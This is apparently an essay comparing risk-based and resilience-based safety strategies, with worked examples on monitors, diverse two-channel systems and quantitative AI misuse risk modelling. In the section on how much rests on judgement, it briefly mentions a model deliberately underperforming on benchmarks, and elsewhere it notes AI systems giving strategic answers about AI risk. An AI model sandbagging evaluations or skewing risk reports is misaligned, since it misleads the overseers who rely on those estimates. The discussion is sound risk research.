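Aven and Thekdi, in *The Importance of Resilience-Based Strategies in Risk Analysis, and Vice Versa*, accept much of the resilience school's argument. A manager can add redundancy without knowing which events it will protect against, just as people can strengthen their immune systems without knowing which infections they will meet. When nobody knows what kinds of event to expect, a risk assessment cannot produce reliable probabilities anyway. But a doctor should not rely on general resistance alone, because studying why particular infections occur leads to better measures against them.

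Aven and Thekdi's other reason is that budgets are limited. In their example, a system copes well with one event and badly with another that is about a million times less likely. A measure against the unlikely event would make the system much more resilient but hardly change the risk. They accept that the measure might still be worth having, but they think managers should consider the risk before paying for it.

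On this view, resilience is one way of managing risk. Risk covers both the events that may happen and their consequences, and resilience concerns the consequences. Former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and others have called for a shift from risk to resilience. Aven (2019) argues in *The Call for a Shift from Risk to Resilience* that this call makes sense only as a proposal to give resilience more weight, not to replace risk analysis with it.

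A year earlier, Linkov, Florin and Trump (2018) had set out the resilience school's case in *An Introduction to 2nd Volume of the Resource Guide on Resilience*. They argue that for highly interconnected systems there is too little data to complete a risk assessment, and too little expertise to identify every threat. They would instead ask which parts of a system would cause the greatest loss of function if they went offline, a question an analyst can answer without knowing what might cause the failure. They would then protect those parts or prepare to restore them quickly.

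This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete list of threats, but it still relies on probability. Linkov and colleagues say that preparing every mile of coast for a Category 5 hurricane would be ruinously expensive, and describe such storms as low-probability events. The expense would look reasonable if a Category 5 hurricane hit every mile of coast each summer, so their advice already depends on a rough judgement of how often the storms come.

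Ranking parts by the loss they would cause also treats all of them as equally likely to fail. Suppose a robotaxi company can afford a backup for only one of two services. Losing its map server would cost $10 million, and losing the link to its remote staff would cost $1 million, so a ranking by loss puts the map server first. But if the server fails once in 100 years and the link fails twice a year, the expected loss is $100,000 a year from the server and $2 million a year from the link. If the two backups cost the same and work equally well, the company should protect the link.

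It can reach that conclusion without accurate failure rates. It has estimated that the link fails 200 times as often as the server, and the choice would change only if the true ratio were below 10, so an error of up to a factor of 20 is harmless. The ammonia plant teams' estimates differed by more than that for several accidents, but the teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most likely.

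A ranking does not show how much to spend in total. If the backup for the link costs $500,000 a year, it pays for itself only if the link would fail at least once every two years without it. To decide whether to buy the backup, the company needs a lower bound on one failure rate, which it can probably get from its own repair records.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. According to the International Risk Governance Center's *Resilience* (2018), some risk managers see risk and resilience as opposed, others as complementary, and others treat one as part of the other. Linkov and Trump's *The Science and Practice of Resilience* (2019) calls them fundamentally different concepts, in that risk analysis deals with preventing or absorbing a shock, while resilience deals with recovering from it. Aven (2021), in *On Some Foundational Issues Concerning the Relationship Between Risk and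 Resilience*, objects that recovery is part of risk too.

The definition matters in practice if it leads an analyst to stop counting harm too early. For Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, *The role of time in risk and risk analysis* (Logan, Aven and colleagues) gives 534 excess deaths after one month and 1,654 after six, because damaged infrastructure kept causing deaths. An analyst who counted only the first month would put the risk from such hurricanes at about a third of its six-month level, and would undervalue anything that speeds up repairs. For this reason, *Risk science offers an integrated approach to resilience* (Aven, Guikema and colleagues, 2022) opposes managing risk and resilience separately.

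Aven has the better argument about priorities, but it relies on a much less demanding risk assessment than the traditional kind. He and Thekdi recommend broad, mostly qualitative assessments, with probabilities or probability ranges "whenever found meaningful" and a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind them is. Linkov and Trump call risk and resilience analysis complementary. The remaining question is which decisions need a numerical estimate.

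### Harm that feedback cannot correct

Feedback corrects small errors after they happen, so it cannot help if the first error is an irreversible disaster. Even after a terrible crash, a railway can revise its signalling and run more safely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that this kind of resilience does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible or existential. They would still use its tools to detect near misses, so that people can act before the critical stage.

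For such harm, somebody needs an upper bound on the probability before the system acts. The bound has to cover every time the system will act. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 repetitions is almost 10 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the chance per action has to be below about 1 in 100,000.

Sometimes a physical margin can replace the bound. If the walls of a test vessel can hold twice the pressure that everything inside could produce, engineers don't need to know how often a reaction runs away. This works for hazards whose maximum size engineers can calculate, such as pressure, heat or stored energy. It is much harder for software, because the effects of a mistake have no comparable limit.

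Harm can also happen too fast to correct. An X-29 pilot could not have taken over in time if the computers had stopped, so the aircraft's safety depended on how rarely all of its computer channels failed together. Where designers can slow a system down, they may not need to estimate a probability. If a car always has time to stop for any obstacle its sensors can detect, its designers don't need to estimate how often obstacles appear. The X-29's designers didn't have this option, because the aircraft's instability came from its shape.

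Other failures give no sign before they happen. Suppose a system would have λ accidents a year without a monitor, a share w of them give a warning in time, and the monitor and its fallback deal with a share d of those. The remaining accident rate is

λ × (1 − wd).

If 90 per cent of accidents give a warning, even a perfect monitor can reduce the accident rate only tenfold. Raising the monitor's success rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts the remaining accidents by only about 7 per cent, because most of those accidents give no warning. The designer needs at least a rough estimate of w, the share of accidents that give a warning, to see that the money should be spent elsewhere.

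Inspection can reveal some silent failures, as when an engineer finds a crack in a bolt before it breaks. A ranking is usually enough to choose what to inspect, but deciding whether the risk from everything left uninspected is tolerable requires an upper bound on that risk.

Neither school can do much about a danger that nobody has conceived of. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* argues that risk analysis and resilience analysis are both impossible before such a threat occurs. General protection may still help, but nobody can show beforehand that it will be enough.

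### Accepting what remains

Some risk remains after the monitors, fallbacks and margins are in place, and a regulator or company has to decide whether to accept it. To compare the risk with a limit, they need only an upper bound. If a plant's accident rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a million years and the limit is one in 10,000, the plant passes, and narrowing the range would waste effort. If the limit falls inside the range, they have to collect more data, change the design or demand a margin below the limit, like the one Benjamin and colleagues proposed to NASA.

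Engineers can sometimes compare two options without knowing how often a hazard will occur. Suppose one braking system fails on 1 in 1,000 obstacles and another on 1 in 3,000, and nobody knows how many obstacles the car will meet. The second system will have a third as many failures on average, because both would face the same number of obstacles. The company can therefore tell which system would improve the car, but it needs to estimate the number of obstacles to decide whether either system is safe enough to sell.

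A decision implies odds even if nobody states them, as in Knight's urn example. Those odds are easy to calculate when the decision is whether to stop a running system.

### When a monitor should stop the system

Suppose a monitor estimates that harm will follow with probability p if the system continues, and that stopping would prevent it. Stopping costs s and the harm would cost H. Continuing has an expected cost of pH, so the monitor should raise the alarm when

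p > s ÷ H.

If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as a stop, the threshold for stopping is a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. A well-set monitor will therefore make many unnecessary stops for each accident it prevents.

The estimate of p needs to be accurate only when it is close to the threshold. The table shows the effect of a tenfold error in the estimate, with losses measured in stops.

| True probability of harm | Better choice | If the estimate is ten times too low | If it is ten times too high |
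|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Continue | Same choice | Same choice |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Continue | Same choice | Stops needlessly, expected loss 0.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Stop | Continues, expected loss 4 | Same choice |
| 10⁻² | Stop | Same choice | Same choice |

A tenfold error can change the decision only if the true probability is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Within that range, an underestimate can cause a loss equivalent to up to nine stops, while an overestimate causes a loss of less than one. This is a good reason to err on the side of caution, and to use the mean when the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 10⁻⁴, exactly at the threshold, but the expected loss depends on the mean, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the monitor should stop the system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also chose means for its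 safety goals.

The rule becomes less simple when stopping is itself dangerous. If a stop causes an equally bad accident with probability q, the threshold rises to

p > s ÷ H + q.

A car that stops in a freeway lane might cause a serious crash once in 1,000 stops. The threshold is then 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times higher than before, and almost all of it comes from q. Improving the fallback, for example by enabling the car to reach the hard shoulder, would do more good than refining the estimate of p.

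If the monitor will check again in a second and can still stop the car then, p should cover only the harm that will become unavoidable within that second. If p were the probability of a crash over the whole journey, it would be too high for the monitor ever to let the car set off.

Calculating p while the system runs requires a risk-estimation method such as ReSonAte, described earlier. Many monitors use a fixed limit on speed, distance or temperature instead of estimating a probability. Whoever chose the limit still traded false alarms against missed ones, perhaps without noticing.

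### A monitor that may be perfect

The alarm rule concerns a single moment, but accepting a monitored system for years of service requires knowing how often the main system and its monitor will fail together. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities usually gives the wrong answer, even if different teams built the two parts.

Suppose 1 in 100 of the situations that call for a safety system to act is difficult. Two separately written programs each fail in a tenth of the difficult situations and never in the others. Even if their failures within the difficult situations are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities, which are 1 in 1,000 each, would give one in a million. That is a hundred times too low, because when one program fails, the situation must be difficult, and the other is therefore more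 likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply probabilities after all. Their idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it could plausibly be called fault-free, and its required failure probability was at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

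Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail because of its design, however long it runs. If p(A) is the probability that the main channel fails on a demand, and p(B) is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, then

probability that both fail ≤ p(A) × p(B).

The proof starts from the fact that the pair cannot fail if the simple channel is perfect. If that channel is imperfect, we assume the worst case, that it fails whenever the main channel does. The pair then fails only when the main channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel, so it does not affect whether the main channel fails on a particular demand. For known values of p(A) and p(B), the probabilities therefore multiply.

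Several assumptions support the result:

- The engineers have correctly defined what counts as a dangerous failure.
- Either channel can make the system safe by itself, and almost no machinery connects the two.
- Hardware breakdowns are rare enough to ignore, or the analyst counts them separately.
- Whatever would make an assessor doubt both channels at once, such as a misunderstood requirement, goes into a separate term for common causes.

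With that term, which Littlewood and Rushby call C, the bound is approximately

C + p(A) × p(B).

They suggest that 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p(A) and 10⁻² for p(B) are plausible and conservative values for a well-designed system. Adding C to the product of p(A) and p(B) gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If p(A) and p(B) were both 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of the common causes. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for claims about common causes, so improving the channels further would hardly change the total under that limit.

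The main channel's probability of failure can be estimated from tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 realistic demands without a failure support a claim of 10⁻³ per demand. Tests can't prove that the other channel is perfect, though a single failure would disprove it. The probability that it is imperfect therefore comes from expert judgement, based on how simple the channel is and how thoroughly people have analysed it or proved it correct. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities.

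Littlewood and another colleague later avoided the assumption of independent beliefs by multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95 per cent sure that p(A) is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that p(B) is, they can be 85 per cent sure that the failure probability of the pair is below 10⁻⁸. The other 15 per cent may still contain nearly all the risk, as it did for Strigini's imaginary airliners. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

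A run-time monitor differs slightly from a second shutdown system, because the main system works all the time and has a failure rate instead of a failure probability per demand. If it fails dangerously F times an hour, and the two share parts that fail M times an hour, the rate of missed failures is at most

M + F × p(B).

The driving system from earlier makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours. If its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the second term is 10⁻⁸ an hour, and nobody has had to stage thousands of emergencies to support that figure. But if the monitor uses the same camera as the driving system, and the camera fails without warning once in ten million hours, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, with more than 90 per cent of it coming from the camera.

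Littlewood and Rushby also count false alarms. Suppose the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect in a way that causes false alarms, and that if it is, it raises one every 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then 10⁻⁵ an hour, which hardly matters if an accident is 10,000 times as bad as a stop. But if a false alarm were as bad as an accident, the monitor would cause as much harm as the driving system did without it, and the company would do better to leave it out.

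A false alarm came close to being that bad on an American Airlines Airbus A300 in May 1997. The aircraft had stalled repeatedly and was rolling violently. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, so it reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' main instrument screens went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

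The opposite mistake endangered an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines lost power because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer discarded its warning unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

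A smaller p(B) would not have helped in either case, because perfection means only that a monitor correctly checks what its designers told it to check. How well what it checks matches the real danger varies between situations, and Littlewood and Rushby would measure that match as a reliability.

The bound also helps little when the monitor has to recognise pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that guards for a self-driving car are difficult to build without relying on machine learning to perceive the road. Nobody can credibly claim that such a monitor is perfect, so p(B) is close to 1 and the bound is little better than the failure rate of the driving system alone. The monitor may still prevent many accidents, but its designers have to measure how many.

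### Making do with less than a full probability distribution

Most of these decisions need a threshold, a bound or a ranking, and none needs a precise probability for every outcome. Analysts have developed several methods for making decisions without precise probabilities. Shortridge, Aven and Guikema (2017), in *Risk assessment under deep uncertainty*, compared three of them on a simple example problem and found that they can lead to different decisions.

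The earlier pump example shows why. A plant has two identical backup cooling channels, and the accident rate depends mainly on β, the share of channel failures with a common cause. Suppose the regulator's limit is 5 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year, and the evidence about β is poor.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative uncertainty factors | A best estimate of β (5%) and a rating of the knowledge behind it | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year, weak knowledge |
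| Probability bounds | A range for β (1% to 10%) | Between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year |
| Robust decision making | Many values of β and several possible designs | Identical channels meet the limit only if β is below about 4.9% |

With the first method, the plant narrowly misses the limit, and the regulator must decide how much the weak knowledge matters. With the second, a cautious regulator would refuse the licence because the upper bound is twice the limit. The third focuses on the design, since a second pump of a different make might keep β low enough even if nobody can say exactly how low.

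Probability bounds are the closest of the three to an ordinary PRA. The analyst replaces each uncertain probability with a range and calculates the lowest and highest results that the ranges allow. The analyst can also drop the assumption that failures are independent. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the analyst knows nothing about how their failures are related, the probability that both fail can be anything from zero to one in 1,000. In the pump example this gives between zero and 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, so the analyst needs to know something about common causes to get a useful answer.

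Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure that the analyst has partly made up, and if the whole range lies on one side of the limit, it is enough to decide whether the limit is met. But the ends of the range are also estimates, and the range, like any PRA result, leaves out accidents that are missing from the tree.

Robust decision making starts from the possible decisions. Analysts simulate how each one would perform in many futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and prefer a decision that does acceptably in most of the futures. Shortridge and Guikema (2016), in *Scenario Discovery with Multiple Criteria*, evaluated the approach for adapting to climate change, where experts often cannot agree on the probabilities.

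Suppose a computing company must choose how much spare capacity to buy without knowing how large the next surge in demand will be. The table shows invented costs, in millions of dollars, for the capacity and any outage combined. "Regret" is an option's cost minus the cost of the best option in the same future.

| Spare capacity | Small surge | Medium surge | Large surge | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
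| Little | 1 | 11 | 31 | 25 |
| Moderate | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Large | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

One common rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is moderate capacity. The analyst can make this choice without assigning a probability to any surge, and can use the same costs to work out which probabilities would change it if the company wanted the lowest average cost. Large capacity would be better than moderate capacity only if a large surge were more likely than not, and little capacity only if a small surge had at least an 80 per cent chance. The managers can probably agree that neither is true, even if they could never agree on exact figures.

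The rule's weakness is that its result depends on which futures are listed. Suppose someone adds an extreme surge, in which the three options would cost 101, 43 and 16. The largest regret for moderate capacity rises to 27, and the rule now favours large capacity, even if the extreme surge has only a 1 in 1,000 chance. Whoever draws up the list is making an unstated judgement about probability, because leaving that surge out treats it as impossible and including it gives it as much influence as any other future.

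Some researchers prefer to state that judgement openly. *A subjective Bayesian framework for synthesizing deep uncertainties* offers a way to combine conflicting climate projections using stated degrees of belief. It argues that common shortcuts, such as analysing only a few projections or treating all of them as equally likely, can lead analysts to underestimate the risk and can hide which assumptions the decision depends on. Stated beliefs can be wrong too, but a colleague who thinks the extreme surge is ten times more likely can change that one figure and see whether the company should buy more capacity.

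## The dispute over advanced AI systems

Some researchers also want risk assessments of general-purpose AI to include numbers, so that a single disputed figure can be changed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) hope that published estimates will let experts find exactly where they disagree.

The risks of general-purpose AI are especially hard to estimate. A model that can write an accounting program may also help someone write malicious software, and the company that trained it cannot list everything that millions of people will ask it to do. Supporters of risk estimation and of adaptive control have taken much the same positions as in nuclear power and aviation, but they have far less of a record to draw on.

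### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

A fault tree works for a cooling system because engineers can divide the system into parts, such as pumps and valves, and look up how often each fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), explains why this method does not work for a neural network. Nobody can divide the network into parts with separate failure rates. Its developers retrain it, and its users connect it to new tools. It may also satisfy its objectives in a way that its designers did not anticipate, creating a path to failure that is missing from the analyst's fault tree.

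Wisakanto and colleagues keep the basic method of probabilistic risk assessment but look for hazards in the system's properties instead of in component failures. The assessor reviews the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. A strong capability can be as hazardous as a weak one. The assessor then traces paths from a capability to the harm it might cause, and from a harm back to the capabilities it would require. Because data are scarce, the assessor estimates likelihoods in bands, such as orders of magnitude, and must record the assumptions behind each estimate.

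In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) summarise the likelihood calculation as

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if there is misuse).

Suppose an assessor puts these probabilities at 50 per cent, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The result is 1 in 2,000, in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Raising any one of the three by half would leave the result in the same band, but making misuse ten times more likely would move it up one band. Using bands therefore makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the estimates. The formula is less suitable for a model that causes harm by pursuing a goal of its own, because the middle term assumes that a person misuses the model.

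Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for dangers that nobody has thought of. Benjamin and colleagues could use the record of early rocket flights to suggest how large NASA's margin should be. General-purpose AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so the size of its margin is a guess.

### From a benchmark score to a ransomware bill

Murray and colleagues estimate risk in six steps:

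1. Choose a small set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who have no useful AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a system with a given score.
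6. Combine the answers by drawing values at random many times, as in the pump example.

In one of their nine cyberattack scenarios, gangs of about ten people steal and encrypt the data of companies with 75 to 250 employees and demand a ransom. The table shows the estimates without AI, with ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Quantity | Most likely value | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
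| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Reports on the size of criminal networks, industry surveys and several assumptions |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 75 to 500 | A compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given only for each step | Nine steps, each with a 50 to 90% chance of success, estimated from security reports and reviewed by an expert |
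| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | Given only for each part | $650,000 for recovery, from a survey by the security company Sophos, plus an average of $165,000 in ransom |

Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year.

Assumptions accumulate quickly in the estimate of the number of gangs. Murray and colleagues assume that eight criminal networks have about 700 affiliates between them, that 200 of these affiliates are ten-person gangs, and that 40 per cent of those gangs attack companies of this size. Using percentages from industry sources, they then count only the 40 per cent that both steal and encrypt data and, of those, the 29 per cent that get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten gangs.

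As a check, they scaled up the gangs' implied income to cover all ransomware criminals and got $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This gives some support to the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The scaling also relies on the same guess about the number of affiliates.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. In October 2025 the best scores they used were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. They used each score to identify the hardest task that a system with that score could solve, then asked for an estimate of each quantity if attackers had that system. A language model playing the part of five cybersecurity experts produced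 the estimates in the next table.

| | No useful AI | October 2025 scores | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that all nine steps succeed | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Most likely values multiplied together | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |
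| Most likely total in the simulation | | $103 million | $196 million |
| Simulated range (5th to 95th percentile) | | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The figures of $102 million and $103 million are not directly comparable, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The first is a simple product, and the second is the most common result of a simulation. As in the pump example, a few very high results pull up the average, while the most common result stays low. Multiplying the most likely values in every column gives a fairer comparison, and by that measure the damage rises about two and a half times. This estimate is still rough, since Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values in this way is statistically unsound.

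AI has advanced quickly since October 2025, so the last column is probably closer to the present than the middle one.

### How much rests on judgement

Nobody has measured how much an AI system that solves a particular benchmark task helps a criminal. The increases attributed to AI therefore rest entirely on judgement, and even the figures without AI rest partly on it. For this scenario, Murray and colleagues also consulted nine of the 43 human experts they had approached. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their probability estimates largely agreed with the model's, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower.

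Neither the human experts' estimates nor the language model's are a safe reference. One expert's figure for attackers using AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the latter. Another expert gave the same answer at every level of AI capability. In two of the nine scenarios, the language model's estimates implied that the AI of October 2025 reduced the risk. The model's written reasons suggested that such tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the narrow ranges the model gave, which cut off the highest values and so lowered the average.

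Small errors also compound. If experts overestimate the probability of each of the nine steps by 5 per cent, the estimated overall chance of success will be 55 per cent too high.

The model's omissions are at least as important. A network of causes and effects like this one normally includes a "leak" term to cover any routes to harm that the analyst has left out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which makes the estimate too low. Wortman and Kee criticized reactor studies for the same omission. Other simplifications make the estimate too high, because the model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond, and nobody knows which error is larger.

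A single cause could also make every scenario's estimate too low. If testers fail to bring out all of a model's abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every estimate that uses them. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included the probability of this in their calculation, it would outweigh any other figure. Such a failure has the same effect as the common-cause failure in the pump example, and adding more scenarios would not help.

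To test whether expert review catches mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in the field with the most data.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can help set priorities, which is also what Apostolakis thought PRA did best. For the ammonia plant, several independent teams had at least agreed on which accidents mattered most, but the cyberattack models have not had a comparable test.

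### The case against the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can count similar past events, but there are none. A scientist can calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The remaining way is personal judgement, which they regard as too weak a basis for costly or restrictive policies.

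A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can predict events that almost never happen, and nobody can check that skill. By the rule of three, rejecting an estimate of 1 per cent would take about 300 comparable cases without a catastrophe, and humanity has only one history. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with a strong general record put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

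*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) proposes making society more resilient. It favours measures that would help whether the danger is large or small, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the defences around likely targets. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. The paper opposes confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure.

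Their argument about extinction applies less to ransomware. Companies suffer ransomware attacks every week, so people can count how often they happen, even if reporting is poor. Knight would have called much of the first column in the table a risk and the increase from AI an uncertainty. The objection is therefore strong against the second and third columns and weaker against the first.

Murray and colleagues offer another argument for numerical estimates. If assessors predict only that AI will "significantly" increase damage, almost any outcome will fit. If they predict a tenfold increase and the damage hardly changes, they have to find their mistake. This is a good argument for estimating harm that happens every year, but a weak one for estimating the risk of a catastrophe that should never happen.

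Bloomfield and Rushby's objection that people cannot learn from an irreversible disaster and do better next time also applies to resilience. Relying mainly on recovery assumes that irreversible harm is unlikely or that warnings will come in time. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect AI to spread through society gradually, which would leave time to adapt. Those reasons support a judgement about likelihood, even though they do not quantify it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputed this view in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) and objected to giving dangers a lower priority because they are speculative.

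The two sides are closer on what to do next. Incident reporting would give the modellers data they lack, and stronger defences would lower several of the probabilities in their scenarios. The two sides disagree mainly about burdensome measures, such as delaying a model or restricting access to it, because these are hard to justify without some idea of how likely the harm is.

### Safety cases that change after release

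A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers usually finish it before the system enters service. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) propose connecting the safety case to measurements made during operation. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. They derive safety indicators from the risk model behind the safety case, then use the measured values to revise the estimated risk.

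Suppose the safety case assumes one wrong turn in 10,000 trips, and the aircraft make five in their first 10,000. If the assumption were right, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4 per cent, so the engineers should revise the estimate and everything in the safety case that depends on it.

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a similar system for advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). In their example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot carry out certain cyberattacks. If new tools later raise its test scores, software can flag the claims that relied on the old scores, and people can decide whether the argument still holds.

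This combines an assessment before release with monitoring afterwards, and it suits AI well because the evidence goes out of date quickly. But aircraft on taxiways produce useful counts every day, while a catastrophic misuse of AI might happen once, without any earlier count to learn from, so the developer has to watch for precursors instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), mentions incident databases, reports on attackers and logs of how people use a model. The 22 experts at the workshop the paper draws on did not settle how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a newly documented kind of attack.

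An updated safety case protects people only if the developer can still act on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so the decision before release matters much more.

### What the modellers have not solved

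Jackson and colleagues are well placed to describe the weaknesses of AI risk models, because their co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto. They say that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, since each covers a small part of what could go wrong. Murray and colleagues, for example, modelled only nine scenarios, although their classification allows about 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, many of them implausible.

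A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. Suppose a regulator's limit is $1 billion of expected damage a year and the nine scenarios add up to $400 million. The system meets the limit only if everything outside the model adds less than $600 million, and the model contains no information about that. If the nine scenarios added up to $1.5 billion, the regulator could refuse permission without further modelling.

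The workshop found no objective way to decide how many scenarios are enough. Cybersecurity has established lists of what attackers do, but there are no past cases of an AI system escaping human control from which to draw up a similar list.

Validating AI risk models is even harder. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but AI has not yet caused the catastrophes that these models describe, and waiting for one would defeat their purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's conclusions hold under reasonable changes to its inputs. This check can expose a fragile model, but a model that passes may still be wrong.

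They also suggest testing one part of a risk model at a time, for example by giving some novice hackers an AI system and others none. Such experiments are useful but need many participants. In the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates put the chance of success at the first step, gaining access, at 66 per cent, up from 60. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 1,000 independent attempts in each group. Experiments can therefore confirm large effects much more easily than the modest ones that make up much of this estimate.

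Feedback is another difficulty, because defenders respond to attacks and attackers then change their methods, while most risk models describe a single moment. Jackson and several of her co-authors had earlier proposed a model that includes defenders. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some events change the probability of others. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops. It also needs many estimates, because an event with ten possible yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations of causes, each of which may need its own probability.

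The workshop's answer to much of this was to build several models with different assumptions and compare them. If the models give different totals for the damage but show the same protection helping most, a company can still choose that protection. The models could share a blind spot, though, especially if their estimates all come from similar language models. Jackson and colleagues warn of a related circularity, in which more capable AI systems might give biased or strategic answers about the risks of AI.

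### What rules and companies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes both approaches. Companies that sign its safety chapter must model the most serious risks of their most advanced models and estimate, in words or numbers, how likely and severe the harm would be. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods, but according to Jackson and colleagues, it does not define them and experts have not agreed on what they are. After release, the companies must monitor their models, report serious incidents and update their safety reports, normally at least every six months for their most capable models.

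California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, and review it every year. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law sets numerical thresholds for the harm but no maximum probability, and a company that judges a catastrophe to be very unlikely does not have to state a numerical probability.

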